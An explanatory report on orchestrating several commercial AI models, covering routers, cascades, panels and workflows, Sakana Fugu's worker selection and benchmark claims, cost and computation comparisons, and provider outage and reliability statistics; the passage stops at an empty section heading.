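# Multi-model orchestration on commercial AI services: reliability, dependence on providers and the safety of delegating to closed models

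## What is a multi-model orchestration system, and what can its operator see?

A multi-model orchestration system is software that divides a task among several AI models and combines their outputs into one result. The models usually come from different companies, which charge for each use over the internet. Organisations mostly build such systems for practical reasons. One model may read scanned documents cheaply while another writes better, and a spare model is useful when a provider's service goes down.

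In this field, a model is nearly always a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text in reply. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run, study or alter the model. A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. Customers send requests to an endpoint, the network address for a named model. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that customers cannot inspect the weights, the internal workings or the provider's instructions to the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many systems use both kinds.

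The operator is the organisation that runs the orchestration system and relies on its results. The orchestrator divides the task, chooses which model does what and combines the results. A worker is a model that receives the task or a piece of it, and the worker pool is the set of models that the orchestrator may call. Pools can look more varied than they are. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their orchestrator a pool of twelve models, ten from OpenAI and two from Google.

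An orchestrator can be a program that follows fixed rules. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes one for multiple-choice questions. The program splits each problem by a set procedure, collects analyses from several models and merges them once, so it assigns work without randomness, though the models' text may still vary. An orchestrator can also be a model. In xRouter, a small language model trained for the purpose picks which other models do the work. Sakana Fugu is a commercial system of the same general kind.

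A router is an orchestrator that only picks which model receives each request. A gateway is a service that passes requests to many providers through one endpoint, so the operator's engineers need to connect their software only once. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes companies setting up gateways and routers so that their engineers can switch models by changing a single line of code. Both are also natural places for a fallback, which sends the request to another model when the first one fails or refuses.

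### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bank uses such a system to prepare credit decisions. A bakery applies for a loan of €200,000 and uploads three years of accounts along with its bank statements. The bank's own engineers wrote the orchestrator. Its workers are an extraction model, a drafting model and a reviewing model, each from a different provider. The application then goes through these steps:

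1. The orchestrator sends the scanned pages to the extraction model, with an instruction to return revenue, profit, existing debt and so on in fixed fields.
2. It checks the form of the reply (is there a number in every field?) and writes a new request containing the figures and the bank's lending policy. This goes to the drafting model, which returns a two-page assessment with a recommendation.
3. It sends the draft, the figures and the policy to the reviewing model and asks for errors and objections.
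4. It attaches the objections to the draft and puts the file in front of a loan officer, who decides.

Each worker model receives only what the orchestrator puts in its request. In this version, the drafting model never gets the scanned pages, so if the extraction model drops a zero from the bakery's debts, the draft will be a sensible assessment based on the wrong debt figure. The reviewing model doesn't get the pages either, unless the bank pays to send them.

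The division of labour itself is realistic. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, recommends much the same split in its *State of AI Engineering* report, with lightweight models for extracting and tagging and the most capable ones for synthesis.

Qian and colleagues divide the orchestrator's work between a router and a separate engine. The router chooses a model and writes a short structured message containing the model's name, settings such as how much randomness to allow, and optionally a new set of standing instructions. The engine sends the request, tries again after a timeout, checks the response and logs what happened. The bank chose its models in advance, so its orchestrator does almost entirely the engine's work.

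### Four designs

The simplest design is a router that picks one model per request and returns that model's answer. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to hundreds of models, sells one called Auto Router. Apart from the added work of choosing a model, a routed request costs about as much and takes about as long as calling the chosen model directly. The router has to guess which model will do well before it sees any answers, and the quality of the result depends on that guess.

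A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks whether the answer looks good enough and calls a stronger model only if it doesn't. Qian and colleagues trace the idea to FrugalGPT, an earlier research system. A current version is Confidence, one of the methods in *Micro-Agent* (2026), released by vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models. If the cheap model costs *c* per request, the strong one costs *C*, and a share *p* of requests escalates, the average cost per request is *c* + *pC*, leaving aside the cost of the check. With *c* at 1 cent, *C* at 10 cents and 30% of requests escalating, the average is 4 cents, compared with 10 cents for always using the strong model. At these prices, the cascade stays cheaper until 90% of requests escalate. The check is the weak point, because a wrong answer that passes it never reaches the stronger model.

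In a panel, several models answer the same question and a further step merges their answers. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* documentation describes one such product. The customer sends a request to Fusion, which looks like a single model. OpenRouter replaces the Fusion alias with a real model and gives it the panel as a tool. When the model calls the tool, the panel members answer in parallel, and an analyst model compares their responses and lists points of consensus, contradictions, gaps and blind spots. The model that called the tool then writes the final answer from that analysis. OpenRouter notes that the customer pays for all these calls, and the wait is at least as long as the slowest panel member takes, plus the time for the analysis and the writing. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar product called Model Council. According to AiNews' *Perplexity launches Model Council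 to cross-validate AI answers across top models*, it sends a query to three models at once, and the merged answer shows the user where they differed.

A workflow is a chain of steps in which later workers build on what earlier ones produced. The bank's system is one. The *Micro-Agent* release includes a general-purpose version, called Workflows, in which the operator either assigns fixed roles or lets a planner model lay out the steps. The software then runs a limited number of worker steps and combines the results into a final response. Because these steps run one after another, rather than in parallel as in a panel, their waiting times add up and mistakes can accumulate.

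Real systems nest these designs. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) presents a router that also decides whether a request needs one model or a panel. The bank could likewise replace its single reviewing model with a panel of three without changing the rest of the workflow.

### What comes back from a closed model

The left column of this table lists what a reply from a commercial endpoint generally contains, and the right column lists what stays with the provider. The details vary by provider. Tokens are fragments of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, that providers use to measure and bill usage.

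| The operator receives | The operator does not receive |
| --- | --- |
| The text of the answer | The weights, or any view of the computation that produced the text |
| Tool requests, in which the model asks the operator's software to search a database, say, or run a calculation | The full reasoning that led to the request |
| Token counts, often including the tokens that went into reasoning | Most of those reasoning tokens, although the customer pays for them |
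| Sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Any way to check the summary against the original |
| A model name | Notice of every serving change behind that name, such as new hardware, new software or lower numerical precision |
| A refusal or an error code, if something stopped the request | The safeguard classifiers (filters that inspect requests and answers and may block, reroute or alter them) and the rules they apply |
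| A reply to the operator's own instructions | Any hidden instructions that the provider added to them |

The provider's software writes the model name into the reply, and nothing else in the reply proves that the name is correct. The reasoning summary also calls for some caution because it may omit an important step, which is one of the risks of delegating work to a closed model.

The operator can see almost everything on its own side. It can keep a record, called a trace, of which worker it called, what it sent, what came back, how long that took and what it did with the result. Qian and colleagues log the selected models, prompts, token counts, response times and whether the task succeeded. Datadog's customers collect enough of this to tell a provider's "too many requests" error from a server fault. For the bank, a good trace would show that the figure for the bakery's debts came from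 the extraction model at 10:42 and that the drafting model used it, but not why the extraction model misread the page.

How much of the trace the operator holds depends on who runs the orchestrator. vLLM's software keeps the policy, configuration and traces inside the router, which operators can run themselves. A Fusion customer sends one request, gets one answer, and has to visit an activity page on OpenRouter's site to see which models ran. If the bank bought its reviewing panel this way, OpenRouter would run the orchestrator, and the bank would depend on OpenRouter's records to know what the panel's models had done.

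### How common these systems are

A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, shows the share of enterprises running three or more AI model families rising from 68% to 81%. (A family is one developer's line of models, such as GPT or Claude.) Messer, an executive who built the affiliate-marketing network LinkShare, uses the chart to support the argument that companies should orchestrate thirty or fifty specialised models.

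Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) published both numbers in January, before the commentary, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. An outside vendor surveyed 100 executives, all vice presidents or higher, at companies in the Global 2000 (a list of the world's largest public companies) with at least $500 million in annual revenue. About 15% of the companies were in financial services. The vendor picked people from its own database who were already deploying AI. Wang and colleagues state that the sample was not random and may over-represent advanced adopters.

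Their wording is also weaker than the chart's. The 81% covers companies using three or more model families "in testing or production", and including testing can raise a figure considerably. In the same survey, 44% of companies had Anthropic's models in production, but over 63% had them in testing or production. Even a random sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about eight points either side of 81%. If the earlier survey was about as large, a rise of thirteen points is only slightly more than sampling error could explain. The use of multiple models probably did rise, since the firm's previous survey, a16z (2025), also found an increase, from 29% to 37%, in companies using five or more.

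More importantly, a company can use several model families without orchestrating them. If its staff chat with ChatGPT, its programmers use Claude and its marketing team is trying out Gemini, it counts towards the 81%, even if no request ever passes through an orchestrator.

Datadog's figures are closer to actual behaviour because they come from the running software of more than a thousand customers. About 70% of those organisations use three or more models. This counts models, not providers, so an organisation using three versions of GPT would qualify, and Datadog finds that companies are slow to retire old versions. It also finds that 59% of requests to AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step work) involved only one service call, while 18% involved three or more. The bank's system, with three calls per application, would be among the 18%.

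F5's *2026 State of Application Strategy Report* (2026) is the only one of these surveys that covers orchestration itself, and it gives a higher number, with 52% of organisations chaining or orchestrating multiple models. F5 sells equipment and software for managing network traffic. It surveyed more than 1,100 IT decision makers, three-quarters of them at companies with revenues between $1 billion and $10 billion. Cloud providers and technology firms made up 45% of the sample and finance 17%. Since 78% of the organisations run at least some models themselves, many of the chains must include workers that the operator can inspect. For this kind of company, 52% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that orchestrates closed models from several providers. The real share is probably much lower, and none of these sources measures it.

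Enterprise spending on models is also concentrated among a few providers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report from another venture capital firm, puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model access at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Open-source models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Wang and colleagues, whose firm is an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first, at about 56%. Both estimates may be right, since they are about nine months apart and measure spending differently. They name the same three leaders, so a bank that wants a separate closed-model provider for each of its three workers will probably end up with the same three companies as other buyers.

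## How does an orchestrator choose and direct its workers, and what is gained?

The bank's orchestrator follows rules that its engineers wrote. Other orchestrators learn from experience which worker suits which job. Sakana Fugu, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched in June 2026, is a commercial example with a fairly detailed public description. A customer sends a request to one endpoint and gets one answer. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promises better results than any single model gives and protection against losing access to one provider. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the system. Fugu sends each input to a single worker, for speed, while Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow for several workers and takes longer. The pool of workers includes Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google.

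### How Fugu picks a worker

Fugu is built on an ordinary pre-trained language model. When the model processes a request, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that encodes what the text is about. A language model normally uses the hidden state to predict the next word. Sakana AI added a second, much smaller output layer, called the selection head, that uses it to score each worker. The higher a worker's score, the more likely Fugu is to send it the request. Fugu doesn't have to generate any text to choose a worker, so the customer waits barely longer than if they had called the worker directly.

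To train the head, the company collected a large set of questions with checkable answers in coding, mathematics and other fields. Every worker attempted every question several times. Call worker *j*'s share of successful attempts *r*ⱼ. The training target for that worker is then

*p*(*j*) = exp(*r*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the workers and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the target favours the best one. Suppose three workers succeed on 90%, 60% and 30% of their attempts at some question, and take τ = 0.3 for illustration. Dividing by τ gives 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. With τ = 0.1 the best worker's target would be 95%, and with τ = 1 only 44%. Training adjusts the head (and a small set of scaling factors inside the language model) until its own probabilities come close to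 the targets across the whole collection.

If two workers succeed on a question 90% and 88% of the time, the gap may be luck, and the formula gives them almost equal targets. A simpler method that labels each question only with its best worker would treat the second worker as no better than one that always fails. The formula depends only on differences between workers, so a question that every worker solves, or that none does, produces equal targets for all. It doesn't include price, so a worker that succeeds slightly more often gets the higher target even if it costs ten times as much.

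The second stage of training uses whole tasks. The company gathered sessions from coding assistants in which a model reads files, edits them, runs the program and reacts to errors over many turns. Fugu chooses a worker again at each turn, and the only feedback is whether the task succeeded. Labelling every turn would take a lot of work, since three workers and five turns already allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences. Fugu's developers therefore used an evolutionary method, which makes many slightly altered copies of the trainable numbers, runs each copy on whole tasks, and averages the most successful copies to start the next round. They found that some workers reason and plan well but are less reliable at operating tools or editing files, a weakness that doesn't show up in one-off questions.

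Both ideas come from *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier research system from the same company. Its coordinator had only 0.6 billion parameters, and training adjusted fewer than 20,000 numbers. Trinity also gave the chosen model one of three roles: thinker (make a plan), worker (carry it out) or verifier (check the result). It stopped when a verifier accepted the answer or after five turns. Fugu drops the roles to save time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Trinity solved 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, the best model in its pool. The training method mattered a good deal. With short output limits and similar training budgets, the evolutionary method reached 61.5% on this benchmark, supervised training 59.2%, and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, 25.3%.

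Trinity's lead was smaller on benchmarks not used in its training. On AIME, a mathematics exam with 30 problems, it scored 50.0% and the best single models scored 46.7%, a difference of one problem. On BigCodeBench, another coding test, it tied with Claude Sonnet 4.

### How Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow

For each request, Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask in plain language, the worker that gets it, and an access list stating which earlier results to include in that worker's request. The format comes from Conductor, a model that Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained for the same company and describe in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). In one example, the problem is to count certain stretches of a list of numbers. Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient algorithm, with an empty access list, and then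 assigns model 0 to implement it in Python, with access to all earlier results. If the bank's loan workflow used this format, the access list would determine whether the reviewing model gets the extracted figures or only the draft.

Training rewards a plan with 0 if the software cannot parse it, 0.5 if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The orchestrator writes several plans for the same question, the software runs them all, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the last less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. Once the orchestrator reliably writes plans the software can parse, a typical group might earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is then 0.625, so training makes plans like the three with wrong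 answers less likely. The 0.5 reward therefore teaches the orchestrator the plan format mostly early in training.

This reward does not penalise cost or extra steps. Nielsen and colleagues nevertheless found that their Conductor came to use about three steps on average, with one or two for general-knowledge questions and often three or four for hard programming problems.

The access list also isolates workers from one another, so that within a workflow each receives only its own history of actions and whatever the list lets through. Sakana AI introduced this isolation to prevent what it calls orchestration collapse, in which every later worker follows the direction set by the first one to touch the files, and the extra workers add little. One of its examples is a bug in Teleport, a program for managing secure access to servers, where validation failed when a user added a second login device.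 Opus traced the fault deep into the server code and got stuck. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT look at the problem afresh, and GPT found that the error began on the user's side, where two processes were competing for the same input. Opus received that finding and fixed the bug. If GPT had started from Opus's full history, it might well have kept searching the server code. Under full isolation, workers would keep repeating each other's file searches, so Fugu-Ultra shares the records of earlier workflows in the same conversation.

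A learned plan can also change which model writes the final answer. In a fixed panel, the same model always merges the answers, and the company argues that such systems rarely do much better than that model on subjects it handles badly. Fugu-Ultra had Gemini merge the answers to a question about the rules of an old computer game, and GPT merge the answers to one in advanced geometry. In both cases the merging model found the error in the earlier attempts. The developers picked these examples, so they don't show how often this works.

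Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 960 problems, beat the best of its workers on all seven benchmarks that Nielsen and colleagues report, averaging 77.3% compared with 74.8% for GPT-5. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower. They attribute the gap to the larger model's better instructions, which would mean that an orchestrator's performance depends on how it instructs its workers as well as which ones it picks.

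### Fugu's benchmark scores

This table compares both June versions with the best of the three named workers on each benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1) |
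| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contests) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
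| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra is ahead on seven benchmarks, level on one and behind on three. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam is 5 questions out of 2,500, effectively a tie. Plain Fugu is also ahead on seven, but it is far behind on MRCRv2 and on SWE-Bench Pro, where it trails Opus by ten points even though it could have sent every task to Opus.

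On a rough average over the eleven benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra scores 74.4 and GPT-5.5, the best all-round worker, scores 70.5. Picking the best worker for each benchmark by hand would give 72.8. So if these scores are comparable, about 60% of Fugu-Ultra's advantage over GPT-5.5 is available to anyone who knows which model is best at which kind of task. The more elaborate orchestration adds around 1.5 points.

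The scores may not be fully comparable. Sakana AI ran Fugu itself but took most of the workers' scores from their providers or from public leaderboards, so Fugu and the workers were often tested with different software. For LiveCodeBench, the company patched its test program, which was rejecting some legitimate solutions, while the workers' scores came from Vals AI, an outside testing firm. For SciCode, it updated several software packages for a similar reason. These repairs are sensible, but they favour Fugu if the workers' tests lacked them. LiveCodeBench also shows the largest lead in the table. Different software could equally have lowered plain Fugu's score on SWE-Bench Pro. LiveCodeBench Pro is a cleaner comparison because the company ran the workers itself, and Fugu-Ultra leads there by 2.4 points.

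The AutoResearch test is also cleaner, at least in its software. An AI agent repeatedly edits the training program of a small language model, runs it, and keeps any change that lowers the prediction error. The company ran each system three times, with 123 experiments per run over about 14 hours. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774, and the best single model with 0.9781. The standard deviation between Fugu-Ultra's own runs was 0.0019, nearly three times the size of its lead. With only three runs each, chance could easily produce a gap this small. Fugu-Ultra does look better than the weakest of the three single models, which averaged 0.9822, but the test doesn't support the company's conclusion that orchestration can beat any individual model at this work.

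Some of the company's other demonstrations show wider gaps. In one, each system wrote a program to recover the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best single model scored 0.642, but plain Fugu scored 0.473. The company also shows Fugu winning four games of blindfold chess, which it says it selected as illustrations.

### Releases since June

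An orchestrator's scores rise when its workers improve. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's announcement of an April test version, reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 54.2% for Fugu-Ultra and 53.4% for its best worker, Opus 4.6. By June, with Opus 4.8 in the pool, the scores were 73.7% and 69.2%. Fugu-Ultra gained 19.5 points in about two months and the best available worker gained 15.8, so a customer who switched to the newer Opus would have got most of the improvement. If the test conditions stayed the same, Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best worker grew from 0.8 points to 4.5.

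In July, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points after another update of the workers, at an unchanged price. (Each new worker also makes the success rates behind the selection head out of date.)

Version 2 followed in September. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) claims the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them the company's own internal test. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.5. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra are not in the pool, so beating them is commercially impressive but does not show that the system beats its own workers. Fugu Max, released at the same time, draws on many open-weight models and costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for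 Fugu Ultra.

In early December 2026, Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, listed four versions of Fugu, including one for cybersecurity. Fugu was not yet available in the European Union, according to the page, so a bank there could not buy it for its loan files. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the comparison of Fugu with its own workers. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the benchmark results to Sakana's own tests and lists the training data, architecture and orchestration recipes as undisclosed.

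### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Fugu-Ultra can call up to five workers, and each may use the customer's tools any number of times. A single model also tends to do better with several attempts at a problem than with one, so a test of what the mixture of models contributes has to give the best worker about as much computation as the whole system uses. The company's benchmark table contains no token counts or costs, and Fugu-Ultra's fixed price per token, which covers the workers, is little guide to how much computation an answer used.

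Repeated calls to one model can produce gains as large as Fugu's, so a lead of a few points over a single call doesn't require a second provider. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model work as manager and workers on 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems, passing notes through shared files. All five models in the main experiment improved, by between 3.6 and 25.6 points, while output tokens roughly tripled. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, went from 80.8% to 88.0%, and the cost of one pass through the problems rose from $3.41 to $11.71. Part of the gain probably came from feedback rather than organisation, because on 73 of the problems the manager was told whether the program passed the public tests, and the single call was not. Gao and colleagues also don't claim to have matched the token budgets.

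Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, matched budgets by comparing their orchestrator with simpler methods that cost about the same per problem. They again used one model in every role. The orchestrator decides when to request a new attempt, have a worker compare several attempts, or submit an answer for checking. The table gives the percentage correct on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over three runs.

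| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Many attempts, model picks the best | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| Many attempts, model merges them | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| Orchestrator decides | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |

The orchestrator scores between 4.7 and 18 points higher than a single call and costs 11 to 22 times as much. It scores almost no higher than the better of the two simple methods for each model, and with GPT-OSS it scores lower. One question is worth two points here, so small differences mean little. The orchestrator's main advantage is that it is more consistent than picking the best attempt, which works well for two of the models and very badly for Gemma. Nearly all of the gain over a single call seems to come from the additional attempts.

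Neither experiment mixes models, so neither shows whether mixing adds anything at equal cost. Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this with Trinity. They gave single models five times the usual token limit, to match Trinity's five turns, and Trinity still scored higher on all four main benchmarks, although it beat Gemini on the MATH500 mathematics test by only about 1.6 points. A higher limit also helps only a model that would otherwise have reached it. A more informative test kept Trinity's turns and roles but sent every turn to the same model. GPT-5 averaged 66.0% in this test, compared with 70.4% for the full mixture. Choosing the best single model for each benchmark would have narrowed that lead to about 1.4 points, close to the figure for Fugu-Ultra, and using only Gemini beat the mixture on one benchmark.

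These Trinity tests limited every model to short answers with minimal reasoning, and Conductor's results suggest that such limits exaggerate the benefit of orchestration. With restricted outputs, Conductor scored 66.7% on AIME and the best single models scored 46.7%, a lead of 20 points. When Nielsen and colleagues lifted the restrictions, the scores were 93.3% and 90.8%, a lead of 2.5 points. The lead also shrank on GPQA Diamond, from 6.1 points to 2.7, and on BigCodeBench, from 2.0 to 0.4. Orchestration helps less when a single model has enough room to reason, because that model can do much of the work itself. Operators today usually rent models that have enough room.

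The best case for mixing models comes from scientific questions with figures. *SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to use 16 commercial endpoints, nine from OpenAI, four from Google and three from Anthropic. At each step, the orchestrator either sends part of the question to one model or submits a final answer. Training was expensive because every step meant a paid call, so the researchers let many attempts branch from the same opening steps and share the calls.

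They began by observing that different models solve different questions. On one of their two benchmarks, the best model answered 42% of the questions correctly, while 74% had a correct answer from at least one of three models. The 74% figure overstates what an orchestrator can achieve, since it would have to identify which model was right each time. A single model also solves more questions over several attempts than in one.

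On 240 test questions, SciOrch averaged 55.2% over five runs (the paper's headline figure of 56.7% is from a single run). These are the main comparisons, with the cost of one pass through the test:

| System | Correct | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro, one call | 52.9% | $5.97 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, vote over several attempts | 53.3% | $14.36 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, debate between copies | 53.3% | $17.65 |
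| SciOrch | 55.2% | $10.42 |

Here, spending more on the best single model raised the score by 0.4 points, while the mixture raised it by 2.3 points for less money. This comparison favours mixing, and Fugu lacks one like it. However, the lead is only about five questions, and another set of 240 could easily shift it by that much. SciOrch had also trained on 176 questions from the same two sources, while Gemini had not. The result makes it likely that mixing helps modestly, and it costs about 1.7 times as much as calling Gemini once.

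A poor orchestrator can also do worse than a single worker. Before training, the same small model with the same endpoints scored 40.0%, about thirteen points below Gemini on its own. One round of training raised this to 45.2%, and it beat Gemini only after all twelve rounds. A router from another research group scored 42.1%, but it could read only text, so it had to work from words extracted from the figures. The bank should therefore try a cheap alternative before it lets a model plan its loan workflow: sending the whole file to its best worker, once and then several times, and comparing the results on old applications whose outcomes it knows.

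## Do several providers keep the system running?

Using several providers can protect a system against the loss of one, as Sakana AI promises Fugu's customers. But it can also make the system fail more often if the work can't continue when one provider is missing.

Suppose three providers are each available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Suppose they also fail independently, meaning an outage at one doesn't change the chance of an outage at another. If any one of them can do a task, the task fails only when all three are down, which happens with probability 0.005³, or for about one request in eight million. If the task needs all three, it succeeds with probability 0.995³, or about 98.5%.

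The bank's loan workflow uses a different provider for each of extraction, drafting and reviewing, so it stops whenever any of the three is down, which would total about 131 hours a year. If the bank rented all three models from one provider whose services always failed together, the workflow would be down for only 44 hours. With a spare for each step, it would be down for about 39 minutes. For example, if the drafting provider could also do extraction, the reviewing provider could also draft, and the extraction provider could also review, the workflow would stop only when two providers were down at once.

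### When providers fail together

Independence is the doubtful assumption. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate services, such as a fault at a cloud company that they all use. Reliability engineers often handle it with the beta-factor model. Let *u* be the share of time that each provider is down, *n* the number of providers, and β the fraction of each provider's downtime that comes from events hitting all of them at once. If any one provider can do the task, the share of time with no provider available is roughly

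β*u* + ((1 − β)*u*)ⁿ

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that all the providers are down at the same time for separate reasons. With *u* = 0.005, β = 0.1 and *n* = 3, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00000009, so availability is about 99.95%. This table gives the expected downtime per year for several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | A tenth of downtime shared |
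| --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| All three needed | 131 hours | 122 hours |
| Either of two is enough | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Any of three is enough | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

With a tenth of the downtime shared, the second provider removes nearly all the downtime that extra providers can remove. A third saves about 11 more minutes a year, and a fourth would save about three seconds. Halving β would save more than two hours, so an operator with two providers gains more by making sure they have little in common than by adding a third. (When the task needs all three, shared failures help slightly, because the outages coincide.)

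The model also favours the operator by assuming that every provider is equally reliable, that every alternative can do the job, and that the orchestrator detects failures immediately and switches without penalty. It is too pessimistic about shared events, which in practice often leave at least one provider running.

Several past outages had causes of this kind. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, describes one from June 2025. Google Cloud copied a faulty quota policy around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the internet's traffic, stored some data with an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. It lost several products for two hours and 28 minutes, including its service for running AI models. In October 2025, a fault in the address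 system of one Amazon database in a single region spread through Amazon's cloud for more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Customers could not have learned of either dependency from their contracts.

### What the outage records show

It is hard to put real numbers into the formula. OpenAI publishes availability figures, but it warns in *Intermittent instability*, an incident notice, that they average over all customer tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's availability may differ. The monitoring company IsDown adds up the incidents that providers report. The table combines its *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) and *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026).

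| Provider | January incidents | January hours | February incidents | February hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 24 | 88.8 | 55 | 282.2 |
| OpenAI | 14 | 44.8 | 23 | 80.2 |
| Google Gemini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 86.4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's incident time adds up to 42% of February's 672 hours, but this overstates Claude's downtime because it counts the same hours twice when incidents overlap and treats a small rise in errors on one model like a complete outage. Still, 99.5% availability would allow only 3.4 hours of downtime in that month, and Anthropic classed 16 of the 55 incidents as major. The zeros may also be misleading, because a company that posts fewer notices looks more reliable. IsDown itself advises against comparing the providers directly because they differ so much in size. An operator can get a better figure by sending a small test request to each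 endpoint every minute and counting the failures.

Repair times vary widely. Anthropic's January incidents lasted 221 minutes on average, although IsDown gives 30 to 60 minutes as typical, so a few long incidents must have pulled the average up. In late March, a network problem disrupted communication between parts of Anthropic's serving system, and the incident stayed open for nearly ten hours (Anthropic, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026). Earlier that month, several OpenAI models had errors for about 30 minutes when an internal scheduler carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure changes at once (OpenAI, 2026).

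Providers rarely publish more than a paragraph about an incident. Two studies from Microsoft give more detail because the researchers could read the company's internal records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs many language models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers, and about 40% of those failures were timeouts. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines, caused about 20% of all the incidents. Engineers needed an emergency software fix in only 28% of cases. They ended many of the others by redirecting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity.

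About 96% of these incidents affected a single endpoint. Another model from the same provider would be a good enough spare for such failures, and it is simpler to arrange because the contract and credentials already exist. However, the remaining 4% may be disproportionately important, since a broad failure also disables every spare at that provider. OpenAI had such a failure in July 2026. The Next Web (2026) counted 12 affected components of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests), 15 of ChatGPT and four of its coding tool Codex.

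*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period at Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024. Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for its other cloud services (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit). People such as engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the gap, and monitoring may have improved since. Ranganathan and colleagues, who studied more recent and more severe incidents, found that about 74% were detected automatically. Even so, an operator that relies on a provider's status page will sometimes learn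 of an incident long after it starts.

Chen and colleagues also sorted severe incidents by symptom and found that 14.5% involved invalid inference, meaning the service replied but the reply was bad. An orchestrator that switches providers only after an error code or a timeout would keep using a worker that fails this way.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

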